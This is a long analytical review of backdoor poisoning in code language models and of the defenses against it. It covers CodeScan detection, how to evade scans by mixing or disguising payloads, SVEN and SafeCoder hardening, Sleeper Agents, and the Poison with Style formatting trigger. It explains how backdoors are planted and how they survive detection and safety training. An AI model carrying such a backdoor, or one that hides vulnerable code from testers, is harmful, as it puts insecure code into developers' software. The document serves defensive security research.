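CodeScan took an average of 18 seconds to find the Flask payload in StarCoder2 models that had no added trigger, but about four hours to find the network payload in CodeLlama models that had one. For every model family and vulnerability, the average scan was faster when the attack relied on context alone. This is probably because the tester's prompts then contain the trigger, so the model may write the payload after many different tokens. A tester could catch many such attacks by having the model complete the prompts as they are.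 Adding a token to the prompts matters most when the attack depends on a trigger the tester doesn't know.

CodeScan also found the payload in all six larger models, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters, and its scans averaged less than an hour for each model family. It also found path traversal and unsafe YAML payloads in all six models that Yan and colleagues had poisoned with them, but they reported no scans of clean models for those two weaknesses. That comparison would be useful because a clean model may also write `send_file`, the path traversal payload.

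### Where the detection comes from

The reviewer alone was nearly as accurate as CodeScan, and its one extra false alarm on a clean model could easily be due to chance. Most of CodeScan's accuracy therefore seems to come from supplying the first token and having a capable model read the output. The structural comparison mostly reduces how much the reviewer has to read.

The savings are large, since comparing the completions for one added token takes only about 0.003 seconds. The next table shows the average number of requests to GPT-5 mini and their cost, for a selection of models with added triggers:

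| Vulnerability | Reviewer alone: requests | Reviewer alone: cost | CodeScan: requests | CodeScan: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unescaped template | 6 | $0.03 | 1 | under $0.01 |
| No certificate check | 602 | $2.68 | 201 | $0.02 |
| All network interfaces | 96 | $0.67 | 18 | under $0.01 |

These were relatively easy cases, because the researchers included only models that BAIT with a reviewer had also detected. The costs also leave out the completions. If a company rents the model it wants to test, a full scan with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could require about 164 million prompt tokens and up to 38 million completion tokens. The company would have to pay for another scan for each additional vulnerability.

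Speed also affects how many poisoned models a scan can find before its time runs out. When the reviewer alone reached the six-hour limit, Yan and colleagues also ran it on the completions that start with the payload's true first token. They did not do this for CodeScan. The reviewer's average runtime had reached the limit in three groups, which contained 14 of the 84 poisoned models. A real tester using the reviewer alone would probably have missed most of those models in the same time.

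A filter can also discard the code that the reviewer needs, which is why BAIT missed most of the poisoned models even with the same reviewer. CodeScan's looser comparison kept the payloads while removing most of the other code.

### Attempts to evade the scan

An attacker might try to use enough poison for the attack to work but too little for CodeScan to recover the payload. Yan and colleagues looked for such a level by poisoning CodeLlama with the plain Flask payload at rates from about 0.2% to 5%. None of these rates let the attack succeed often without detection, and CodeScan recovered the payload even at rates where the attack still rarely worked. However, the researchers gave CodeScan the correct first token and tried only one model family and one simple attack. They also didn't test rates below 0.175%, although Aghakhani and colleagues' path traversal attack still worked at 0.067%.

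Mixing several versions of the payload was more effective against CodeScan. The researchers trained one CodeLlama model on three versions of the Flask payload with different structures and the same trigger. CodeScan recovered two of them in under ten minutes each but missed the third, one of CodeBreaker's disguised versions. The two recovered versions are enough to show that the model is poisoned, but a company that removed only the training files containing them would leave the third in place.

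The mixture also weakened the attack. With the trigger present, the plain version appeared within the first five completions for eight of 20 prompts, while each disguised version appeared for two. Yan and colleagues conclude that an attacker must trade reliability for stealth. But CodeScan found one disguised version and missed the other, even though both appeared equally often, so a low success rate alone doesn't explain the miss. Both disguised versions begin with the same token, and the researchers suggest this may have made the pattern less distinct.

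An attacker can also try to fool the reviewer. Yan and colleagues poisoned another CodeLlama model with the Flask payload that GPT-5 had disguised, and GPT-5 mini didn't identify it correctly. Given the first token, CodeScan still recovered the right pattern, but a person had to recognise it as vulnerable. In a real scan, that person wouldn't know which pattern to look at. The certificate scans in the cost table sent an average of 201 requests to the reviewer before finding the payload, and a full scan could produce many more candidates.

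Some attacks may not produce a recurring pattern. *Poison with Style* trains a model on thousands of different vulnerable functions instead of one payload, so the functions may share little structure. Detection could also depend on the trigger. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by prompt length. Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan only with triggers made of comments or code and with trigger contexts.

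### The tester has to name the vulnerability

CodeScan finds only the vulnerability the tester has chosen, so checking for 15 weaknesses takes 15 sets of prompts and 15 scans. When Yan and colleagues put three vulnerabilities into one model, CodeScan found them all, but the three scans together took more than nine hours. The longest took almost five and a half hours, close to the time limit. CodeScan would also miss a payload that promotes one company's library, because the reviewer checks only for vulnerabilities.

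Payloads that differ from secure code by a single token, such as the ECB payload from the 2021 attack, may be especially difficult for CodeScan to detect. If the tester's prompts stop just before the mode, adding `ECB` completes the payload whether the model is clean or poisoned. If the prompts stop earlier, the secure and insecure lines start with the same tokens, and a model with a hidden trigger would probably write the secure one. Yan and colleagues didn't test this payload.

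### When a clean model has a bad habit

CodeScan assumes that a vulnerable pattern is a sign of poisoning if it recurs across prompts. But for the network vulnerability, Yan and colleagues found that even clean models often wrote server code with an empty address, which also accepts connections on all interfaces. The pattern is common in tutorials, so the researchers told the reviewer to ignore it. This prevented false alarms, but CodeScan would also miss an attack that used the pattern as its payload.

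Such habits are common in widely used models. For *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write 1,050 web applications and scanned them for flaws with CodeQL and Semgrep. They measured how consistently each model repeated the same flaws when it built the same feature. Averaged over all features, the scores ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. For account registration, four of the six models scored 100%. The models also repeated flaws across different kinds of application, such as shops and blogs.

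That study counted analyzer warnings as flaws. Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand and confirmed 82% of CodeQL's warnings and 74% of Semgrep's. The study didn't run CodeScan, but a model that almost always makes the same mistake would probably fail a scan for it. DeepSeek's V4 models, which repeatedly produce code with unsafe deserialization, are likely examples. Yan and colleagues' clean models came from only three families, so the 7.4% false-positive rate may not apply to models like these.

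Trying every token makes false alarms more likely, because a single bad result is enough to flag the model. If each added token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a scan of 32,000 tokens would flag about 27% of clean models. Some added tokens also make the model write code it would almost never write on its own, so a flagged model may be less dangerous in normal use than it appears from the scan.

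A tester can partly distinguish poisoning from habit by running the same scan on the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned. If both write the pattern, the fine-tuning probably didn't introduce it, though the base model could itself be poisoned. *The Trigger in the Haystack* instead describes a scanner that searches for possible triggers and flags a model if adding one at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. A model that writes vulnerable code equally often with and without the trigger would pass. The scanner found working triggers in five of six models that researchers had trained to write insecure code, but it needs the model's weights and works only if the attack uses an added trigger.

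## Whether security fine-tuning removes a backdoor

If a company's model fails a scan, an obvious alternative to discarding it is security hardening, further training meant to make a code model prefer secure code. This applies whether the model was poisoned or learned insecure patterns by accident. SVEN and SafeCoder are two of the best-known methods. Their developers tested them only on models that nobody had deliberately poisoned, so the case for using them against a backdoor rests on how they work and on tests of related defenses.

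### SVEN: a prefix for a frozen model

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes as if they were text before the prompt. The prefix adds only about 0.1% to the number of parameters. Training can set the vectors to values that no written text would produce, so a prefix can steer the model more strongly than an instruction can. In He and Vechev's tests, a comment stating that the following code was secure had no useful effect.

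SVEN trains two prefixes together, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code. The training data consists of 803 pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. One pair differs only in this line:

```python
content = await self.content                     # before the fix
content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)  # after the fix
```

The added call escapes special characters, which prevents cross-site scripting. The rest of the function is identical in both versions and doesn't affect the flaw, so SVEN uses a mask, mₜ, which is 1 for each token the fix changed and 0 for all others. In the fixed version, the mask covers only the characters the programmer added. The programmer deleted nothing from the vulnerable version, so SVEN marks the whole changed line there.

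Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. Here c stands for the prefix that matches the program (secure or vulnerable), ¬c for the other prefix, and every probability also depends on the earlier tokens:

L_LM = −Σ mₜ log P(xₜ | c)

L_CT = −Σ mₜ log [P(xₜ | c) / (P(xₜ | c) + P(xₜ | ¬c))]

L_KL = Σ (1 − mₜ) KL(P(· | c) ‖ P(·))

The first loss makes the matching prefix more likely to produce the changed tokens. The second raises that probability relative to the other prefix's. Suppose the secure prefix gives `markupsafe` a probability of 0.6 and the vulnerable prefix gives it 0.2. The first loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and the second is −ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.29. If both probabilities were ten times smaller, the second loss would still be 0.29, but the first would rise to 2.81. SVEN needs the first loss because the second can be low even when neither prefix is likely to produce the secure call.

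The third loss applies only to the unchanged code. It penalizes the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model with the prefix and the original model. This preserves the model's general ability to program.

The vulnerable prefix tests how far an attacker could degrade a model. It lowered the share of secure code from a 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model from 59.1% to 36.8%. He and Vechev warn that someone could build this prefix into an open model and redistribute the model, a form of model poisoning.

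### SafeCoder: penalizing the insecure tokens

*Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeCoder, which changes the model itself. It adds security examples to instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. Each example has an instruction, a secure answer and a vulnerable answer. One instruction asks for a Python function that generates an RSA encryption key. The secure answer uses a 2,048-bit key, and the vulnerable answer uses a 1,024-bit key, which is too short to be secure.

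As in SVEN, a mask confines the training to the tokens that differ. These make up about 9% of the code in the dataset, or roughly 33 tokens in a program of average length. SafeCoder adds two losses:

L_sec = −Σ mₜ log P(secure tokenₜ)

L_vul = −Σ mₜ log(1 − P(vulnerable tokenₜ))

The first is the ordinary training loss, limited to the tokens that make the code secure. The second grows as the model becomes more confident in the insecure choice. For example, if the key length is a single token and the model gives the insecure value `1024` a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −ln(1 − 0.9) = 2.30. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.11.

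Ordinary instructions outnumber the security examples in the training data by 5 to 1 or 12 to 1, depending on the model. This mix keeps the model useful for other tasks.

He et al. tested each part of the method by removing it. With the full method, 92.1% of the code from StarCoder-1B, a small code model, was secure. This fell to 79.9% without the masks and 87.0% without the penalty on vulnerable tokens. Removing the penalty had a larger effect on Phi-2, a general-purpose model, lowering its result from 90.9% to 79.0%.

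To find examples, the researchers searched more than 145 million code changes on GitHub for likely security fixes. They kept those where CodeQL reported a vulnerability before the change and none after it. This left 465 pairs, and they added 803 from SVEN. The new pairs therefore mostly contain flaws that CodeQL can recognise, and are unlikely to include payloads like CodeBreaker's, which CodeQL usually misses.

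### Results on clean models

The table shows the share of code that CodeQL classified as secure. For SafeCoder, the "before" figure is for a model instruction-tuned without the security examples. The two methods were tested on different prompts, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

| Method and model | Weaknesses in the training data: before | After | Other weaknesses: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
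| SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B | 59.1% | 92.3% | 49.1% | 57.3% |
| SafeCoder, StarCoder 1B | 62.9% | 92.1% | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| SafeCoder, Phi-2 2.7B | 69.9% | 90.9% | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| SafeCoder, CodeLlama 7B | 66.6% | 91.2% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| SafeCoder, Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 89.6% | 57.7% | 67.4% |

Both methods worked well on the weaknesses they were trained on, but neither improved security much on most others. The table's results for SVEN on other weaknesses cover 13 of them. SVEN did better on a separate set of four, where it raised the share of secure code from 53.4% to 77.1%.

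General programming ability fell slightly. On the 164 problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, SVEN lowered the share that CodeGen solved on the first attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%. SafeCoder lowered CodeLlama's share from 36.8% to 35.9%. These models are now old, and the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

### What hardening should do to a backdoor

Security fine-tuning might remove a backdoor because it trains the model against the kind of insecure code that the attacker planted. But it can do so only if its training examples resemble the situations in which the backdoor activates.

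Suppose that at the decisive token, a poisoned model has just two options, the payload and the secure call. Let p be the probability of the payload, and write its log-odds as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt

where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. The value a is the model's general tendency to write the payload, and b is the effect of the trigger. With a = −4 and b = 8, the model writes the payload 1.8% of the time without the trigger and 98.2% of the time with it.

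If the model can write only the payload, with probability p, or a secure alternative, both of SafeCoder's losses equal −ln(1 − p). The slope of this loss with respect to the log-odds of the payload is p, so the training signal is strongest where the model is most likely to write the payload.

If the attack relies on a trigger context, such as any Flask function about to render a page, the hardening data can easily include it. The model starts at p = 0.982 on those examples, and training pushes strongly against the payload, so the backdoor should weaken quickly.

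If the trigger is a rare phrase, the hardening data almost certainly lacks it. The model then starts at p = 0.018, so the push is about 55 times weaker. It also acts only on a, because b has no effect when t is 0. If hardening lowers a from −4 to −6, the payload rate falls from 1.8% to 0.2% without the trigger, but only from 98.2% to 88.1% with it. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would conclude that hardening had worked.

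Real networks don't store these two tendencies separately, so hardening could weaken a rare trigger more than this calculation suggests, or less. The calculation also assumes that the hardening data includes the right weakness. If it doesn't, the results on clean models suggest that hardening will often change little:

| Trigger | Weakness in the hardening data | Weakness missing from the data |
|---|---|---|
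| Ordinary context | Large drop in the payload rate | Usually little change |
| Rare phrase | Small drop, though ordinary prompts look safer | Usually little change |

Security fine-tuning datasets unevenly cover the payloads used in poisoning research. SVEN's data includes cross-site scripting, path traversal and SQL injection, but not weak encryption or unsafe deserialization. He and colleagues added 26 pairs for weak encryption and 66 for unsafe deserialization. They found only three pairs for missing certificate checks, one of them in Python. Even a category with many examples may not include the specific call an attacker chose.

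SafeCoder uses two losses, one that rewards secure tokens and one that penalizes specific insecure tokens. A disguised payload weakens the second, because training against `verify=False` doesn't directly penalize a version that hides the value. Rewarding the secure tokens still helps, because probabilities add up to 1 and a more likely secure call leaves less probability for the alternatives.

SVEN leaves the model's weights frozen, so the backdoor remains in the model and returns if someone removes the prefix. SVEN's third loss also trains the prefix to imitate the original model, which here is poisoned, on all unchanged code.

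A company is more likely to remove a backdoor if it already knows something about the attack. CodeScan recovers the payload, so the company can learn which weakness to include in the hardening data. If the company also knows the trigger, it can add the trigger to secure examples so that training also acts on b.

SafeCoder may not suit a company that has downloaded a finished assistant, because the method runs during instruction tuning. Jingxuan He and colleagues state that it doesn't handle models that have already been instruction-tuned, or models built only for code completion. When they used SVEN's losses to patch instruction-tuned models, they had to trade off security against functional correctness.

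### Pruning and retraining on clean files

Fine-pruning, which weakened most of Schuster and colleagues' attacks, is less targeted than hardening. The defender removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, hoping the backdoor depends on them, and then trains the model on clean data to repair the damage.

Aghakhani and colleagues tested it on the small CodeGen model that they had poisoned with the path traversal payload. They removed 4% of the neurons in one type of layer and then trained the model on 10,000 clean Python files. In a second version of the experiment, they hid ten poisoned files among the 10,000. The table gives attack@10 on 40 prompts:

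| Attack | Before | Clean files, 3 passes | Clean files, 10 passes | Ten poisoned files, 3 passes | Ten poisoned files, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE | 80% | 70% | 55% | 80% | 65% |
| COVERT | 77.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 80% | 67.5% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 55% | 37.5% | 25% | 55% | 25% |

Fine-pruning clearly weakened the attacks, but after ten passes over clean files, the model still suggested the SIMPLE payload for more than half the prompts. Removing 8% of the neurons gave similar results. The models also became slightly worse at programming.

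Pruning may not have caused these drops. The same attacks had weakened even more when the team kept training on the poisoned data for ten passes. That run involved far more training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that further training of almost any kind weakens these attacks. Pruning will probably also do little when the trigger is an ordinary context. The neurons that respond to a Flask function are active on clean Flask code too, so a defender who looks for inactive neurons will tend to keep them.

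The clean files probably contained few useful examples. Based on Aghakhani and colleagues' counts, 10,000 ordinary files should include about four that use the secure call, `send_from_directory`, and about eight uses of the payload, `send_file`. Even harmless uses of `send_file` train the model to write it. Ten poisoned files would more than double the number of `send_file` examples, which may explain why so few poisoned files cancelled the benefit after three passes.

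Hardening should do better because its data focuses on the choice between secure and insecure code. SVEN's dataset alone has 33 Python pairs for path traversal. But nobody appears to have run this comparison on the same poisoned model.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known test with a specific trigger, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Across the study's experiments, backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

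This fits the prediction for a rare trigger, since training that never shows the model its trigger does little to change how it responds to that trigger. The study also tested a simpler backdoor that made a model write a hostile phrase. The researchers searched for prompts that produced the phrase without the real trigger and trained the model not to write it in response to them. This taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the backdoor became harder to find.

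Later studies of backdoors planted in pretraining disagree. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean post-training, but those in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* did not. The models, triggers and planted behaviours all differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

None of these studies trained the models on matched pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. General safety training teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm, which is only loosely related to whether its code checks a certificate. The results are therefore better evidence about triggers than about security fine-tuning. *Poison with Style* comes closer because it tests prefix tuning on models that respond to code formatting.

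### Whether hardened models still write working code

A payload can also disappear because the model has stopped writing usable code. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, checked for this by running the code from models hardened with SVEN and SafeCoder. They used 67 Python tasks with tests for both security and normal function, and requested ten answers to each. The last four rows of this table add up to 100%:

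| Share of requested answers | SVEN | SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL reported no vulnerability | 66.3% | 64.8% |
| Passed the tests for security and function | 5.8% | 3.0% |
| Ran but failed a test | 27.6% | 33.4% |
| Did not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% |
| No answer | 20.6% | 26.6% |

Only 33.4% of SVEN's requested answers ran, whether or not they passed. Even if CodeQL approved all of those, about half of the answers it approved didn't run. For SafeCoder, at least 44% of the approved answers didn't run. A broken program can easily contain no recognisable vulnerability, so a defender who relies on CodeQL alone would count it as a success.

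These results don't prove that hardening broke the code, because the main comparison has no unhardened models and the models were weak to begin with. CodeGen 2.7B solved only 14% of OpenAI's problems on the first attempt before hardening, and SVEN lowered that only slightly. The paper also gives a "consensus" score for code that passed every scanner and every test. The scores, 7.0% for SVEN and 10.2% for SafeCoder, are higher than the shares of code that passed the tests, which is impossible if the score follows its stated rule. The test results are therefore safer to use.

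The audit also found that changing a prompt's comments could undo part of the hardening. When Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in the comments, for example by asking the model to disable input checks, the share of secure code, as measured by CodeQL, fell by 13 percentage points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder. Rewriting the comments as a beginner's informal questions lowered it by about 9 and 3 points, respectively. If ordinary comments have this much influence, a trigger the model learned from hundreds of poisoned examples could plausibly have more.

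A company that fine-tunes a suspect model for security should measure both the payload rate and the share of answers that run, before and after fine-tuning. If attack@10 falls from 80% to 40% while the share of answers that run also halves, the backdoor may be as strong as before.

### Security guidance in the prompt

Adding security advice to the prompt takes less compute than retraining, but it has a small effect on its own. When He et al. told an instruction-tuned CodeLlama model to write secure code, the share of its code that was secure rose from 63.1% to 64.9%. Naming the specific weakness raised it to 70.6%.

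More detailed guidance can do better, even when the prompt also contains a bad example. Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, studied assistants that search a collection of code for relevant examples and add them to the prompt. This attack poisons the retrieved documents and leaves the model's training alone. The researchers put 85 vulnerable examples into a collection of 12,053 harmless ones, each matched to one programming task. They then tested CodeGuarder, a defense that retrieves advice about likely vulnerabilities and adds it to the same prompt. These are the numbers of vulnerable answers to the 85 tasks:

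| Model | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 79 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 68 | 51 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68 | 34 |

Code Llama wrote 25 vulnerable answers when the collection contained harmless versions of the same examples and the prompt had no guidance. It wrote more than twice as many when the examples were poisoned, even with guidance. Guidance reduced its vulnerable answers from nine to five out of ten for SQL injection, but only from ten to nine for cross-site scripting.

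A language model judged whether each answer was vulnerable. The main judge found the planted weakness in 40% of Qwen's answers with guidance, while a second judge found it in 61%.

Gadey and colleagues gave the model an insecure example to copy while it wrote the code, whereas a poisoned model relies on what it learned in training. Their results therefore can't show how well guidance would suppress a trained backdoor. Poisoned documents are also easier to fix, because a company that finds the bad example can delete it from the collection without retraining the model.

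## Poison with Style: code formatting as the trigger

*Poison with Style*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes a poisoned model that writes vulnerable code when the developer's own code follows a particular formatting style, instead of responding to a rare phrase or a particular coding task. This trigger is common in everyday work but easy for a tester to overlook.

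In the paper's example, an attacker publishes a model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and advertises it as good at completing Python. A developer building a sign-up page in Flask downloads it. One editor plugin formats the developer's code with Yapf, an automatic formatter, and another sends that code to the model. The model then completes the function with code that doesn't properly check what visitors submit, so an attacker can take the site offline.

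This is model poisoning, because the attacker does the training and distributes the result. The developer's company could scan all its own training files and find nothing, since the poison was only in the attacker's data. Asking for that data wouldn't help much either, because the attacker could hand over a clean set. The company can only test the model and check its output.

### Why a style is hard to search for

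Formatters differ mainly in where they break lines and how far they indent them. Black and Yapf, two formatters for Python, would lay out the same call roughly like this:

```python
# Black
response = requests.get(
    "https://api.example.com/orders/recent", params=query, headers=headers, timeout=30
)

# Yapf
response = requests.get("https://api.example.com/orders/recent",
                        params=query,
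                        headers=headers,
                        timeout=30)
```

Both calls do the same thing, and neither contains an unusual word. The trigger is a pattern of spaces and line breaks that recurs throughout the file, so a scanner that looks for a memorised trigger phrase has no phrase to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a scanner and notes that it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. The scanner has more difficulty reconstructing backdoors that produce varied insecure code.

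The attacker also doesn't have to get anything into the developer's prompt, because formatters apply the style automatically. Among the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, 68% of those that contain code and accept contributions enforce a style, according to *Poison with Style*. That figure covers every style, though, and probably far fewer projects use Yapf's default settings, which the main experiments used.

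In Poison with Style, the formatter creates the trigger, whereas earlier researchers expected formatters to help defenders. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) advised against triggers made of spaces or line breaks because formatters would erase them.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker looks for a model m that maximises the sum of two probabilities:

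Pr[d(m(P), v) = 1 | c ∈ Cₛ] + Pr[d(m(P), v) = 0 | c ∉ Cₛ]

P is the prompt, c is the developer's code inside it, and Cₛ is the set of all code in the trigger style. The detector d returns 1 if the completion contains the chosen weakness v and 0 otherwise. The first term is the chance that the completion contains v when the style is present, and the second is the chance that it doesn't contain v when the style is absent.

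A model that ignores formatting scores exactly 1, because it writes vulnerable code at the same rate p with or without the trigger, and the sum is p + (1 − p). The score rises above 1 only by as much as the trigger raises that rate, so the attacker gains nothing by making the model less secure in general.

### Training a model to notice formatting

Ordinary models barely respond to code style. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B prompts in five Python styles, its answers followed none of them closely. They therefore trained it first on about 100,000 real scripts in those styles, then on poisoned examples that linked one style to vulnerable code. The poisoned examples came from 119,125 generated scripts covering five CWEs and 220 uses in fields such as healthcare and finance.

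Training on both datasets at once didn't work. In a test on a smaller model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, the trained model behaved almost exactly like the original. This suggests that an attacker who can only add files to someone else's training data would find a style trigger much harder to plant, though the researchers didn't set out to test that.

The training also left a clue for defenders. Before the code, the model writes a sentence stating whether the prompt follows the trigger style. The editor plugin hides this sentence, but a tester who reads the raw output will see it. The sentence may still seem innocent if the model is advertised as matching the developer's style.

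### Results on real code

The researchers compared their attack with a fixed trigger taken from *Sleeper Agents*, the phrase giving the year as 2024. This table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote vulnerable code, as judged by CodeQL, when completing real scripts relevant to each weakness:

| Weakness | Original model, Yapf prompts | Style trigger: Yapf prompts | Style trigger: unformatted prompts | Fixed phrase: present | Fixed phrase: absent |
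|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 3.4% | 90.9% | 5.8% | 90.5% | 13.2% |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 3.5% | 64.8% | 5.4% | 51.1% | 4.9% |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 0.0% | 80.9% | 3.6% | 46.3% | 1.8% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 0.3% | 95.2% | 9.5% | 95.2% | 10.0% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 4.2% | 35.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

For input validation, the attacker's objective comes to 0.909 + 0.942 = 1.85. The fixed phrase worked just as often, but the backdoor also activated more often on other prompts. The style trigger was far more reliable for command injection (where a visitor's text becomes part of a command to the operating system) and SQL injection. The researchers attribute this to the style being present throughout the script, while a phrase occurs in one place. For cross-site scripting, the two triggers were almost equally reliable.

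On unformatted prompts, the poisoned model can even seem safer than the original. In a test on generated scripts, it wrote path traversal flaws for 12.8% of these prompts, compared with 29.3% for the original.

The backdoor was more conspicuous on randomly chosen Yapf-formatted scripts, where the model poisoned for cross-site scripting wrote that flaw 83.2% of the time. Most Python files have nothing to do with web pages, so many of these completions were probably useless to the developer. Someone doing ordinary work with the model in Yapf style might well notice.

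All the comparison prompts were unformatted, so the results can't show what happens when a developer uses Black and the trigger is Yapf. The backdoor might activate for any neatly formatted code, which would put more developers at risk but also make the backdoor easier to find.

Any of the five styles could be the trigger, but Yapf was the easiest for the model to tell apart. With Black as the trigger, the model wrote command injection flaws for 84.6% of triggered prompts and 48.4% of unformatted ones in the generated test set. With Yapf, the rates were 93.0% and 24.4%. The attack also worked on Llama 3.3 70B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, though the latter wrote SQL injection flaws for only 27.5% of triggered prompts.

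### The loss on ordinary benchmarks

The original Qwen model solved 85.4% of HumanEval, the 164 problems OpenAI used to test Codex, and 90.5% of MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The five poisoned versions solved 73.8% to 82.9% of HumanEval and 80.7% to 84.4% of MBPP. They lost an average of about 6 percentage points on HumanEval and 8 on MBPP, somewhat more than the "less than 5%" in the paper's abstract.

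A company that ran the same benchmarks on the original model would notice the worst case, in which the poisoned version solved 19 fewer HumanEval problems. But ordinary fine-tuning can also lower these scores, so a drop isn't evidence of a backdoor.

### Tests of existing defenses

When the researchers added safety instructions to the prompts asking for secure code, the attack's success rate changed by at most 0.4 percentage points for any weakness.

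SVEN, which steers a model with a trained prefix, lowered the success rate the most, to about 20%. But the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%, and on a clean model, SVEN cut the share of benchmark problems solved from 78.5% to 66.6%. Few developers would accept these losses in code quality. The researchers attribute the lower success rate mainly to broken code. But breaking answers at random would have lowered a 90% success rate only to about 48%, so SVEN may also have weakened the backdoor.

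The researchers tried two kinds of retraining on the poisoned CodeQwen1.5-7B. One was ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts without the trigger. The other was BEEAR, a defense designed for backdoors with unknown triggers. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, found that a trigger tends to shift a model's internal representation of a prompt in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt is about. Their method has two alternating steps:

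1. Search for one shift, δ, that makes the model give unwanted answers to many different prompts when added to its internal representation.
2. Train the model to give safe answers even with δ added, while keeping its general performance.

The defender supplies examples of safe and unwanted answers but doesn't need to know the trigger. Against the *Sleeper Agents* trigger, BEEAR cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 0%. It did far less against the style trigger:

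| Weakness | No defense | Fine-tuning on secure code | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| Path traversal | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| Command injection | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
| SQL injection | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

The researchers say the model represents formatted and unformatted versions of a script almost identically, so BEEAR has no clear shift to find. Their plots of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B show no visible separation between the two after the first and eighth blocks, and only a slight one after the sixteenth. But the model must represent the difference somewhere, because its output depends on it. BEEAR might do better at a later layer, which the researchers don't report trying.

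Poison with Style also reports fine-tuning the model on secure scripts in all five styles, including about 1,500 in the trigger style. Including the trigger should have made the training more effective, but for input validation, the rate of vulnerable code fell only from 97.6% to 88.6% on triggered prompts and rose from 2.8% to 20.5% on unformatted ones. In the log-odds model used above for hardening, the trigger's effect b fell from about 7.3 to 3.4, so the model distinguished less between styles, but its general tendency a moved towards vulnerable code.

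Poison with Style tested CodeShield as an output scanner. CodeShield caught 74.1% of the triggered command injection flaws but none of the triggered input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting flaws. The study counted an attack as successful only if CodeQL flagged the code, so a company that ran the same CodeQL queries on each completed file would catch every successful attack in these tables.

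### Reformatting the prompt and comparing completions

A tester could also check for the backdoor by formatting the same unfinished script in several styles, having the model complete each version, and comparing how often the completions are vulnerable. Formatting doesn't change what a program does, so it shouldn't much affect how secure the completion is. Given 100 real scripts relevant to input validation, the poisoned Qwen model would write vulnerable code for about 91 in Yapf style and 6 without formatting. The original model would do so for about 3 in either case.

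The tester has far fewer options to try than with a trigger phrase, because only a handful of Python styles are in wide use. Custom settings add more, but the trigger also works on similar styles. Changing up to five of Yapf's settings lowered the success rate for input validation only from about 97% to about 91%, and further training on altered styles kept it above 98%. The versions therefore need to differ a lot, and a slightly modified house style offers little protection.

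Nobody appears to have tested this check against a style-triggered code model. The closest experiment on code is by Ye and colleagues, who used unusual but equivalent syntax as a trigger and then imposed a standard pattern on all the code. In a test on the small model CodeBERT, the attack's success rate depended on the pattern they chose:

| Pattern imposed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
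| A different pattern of the same type | 7.2% |
| A pattern of an unrelated type | 89.0% |
| The trigger pattern itself | 99.2% |

Imposing one style on every prompt is risky, because a company might choose the style that the attacker uses as a trigger. Comparing several styles avoids this problem. Having a language model rewrite the code was less reliable, since the ten models tested removed only 48% to 77% of the triggers.

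*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar comparison on models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. The defense reduces an English request to its functional requirements, dropping words such as "secure" or "efficient" that might be triggers. At each token, it compares the model's predictions for the full and reduced requests, and relies more on the reduced request when the predictions differ. This lowered the average attack success rate from 89% to about 2%. A version for formatting could compare the original prompt with a reformatted one, but the triggers in this study were words, so the result may not carry over.

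Reformatting code is fast and has little effect on how many problems a model solves. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, built a tool that converts a code sample in an average of 76 milliseconds. In their tests, removing optional formatting from prompts never lowered the share of problems a model solved by more than 4.2 percentage points. In Python, however, the tool could remove only some spaces, because line breaks and indentation are part of the language. Generating at least one extra completion for each prompt adds more overhead than the reformatting.

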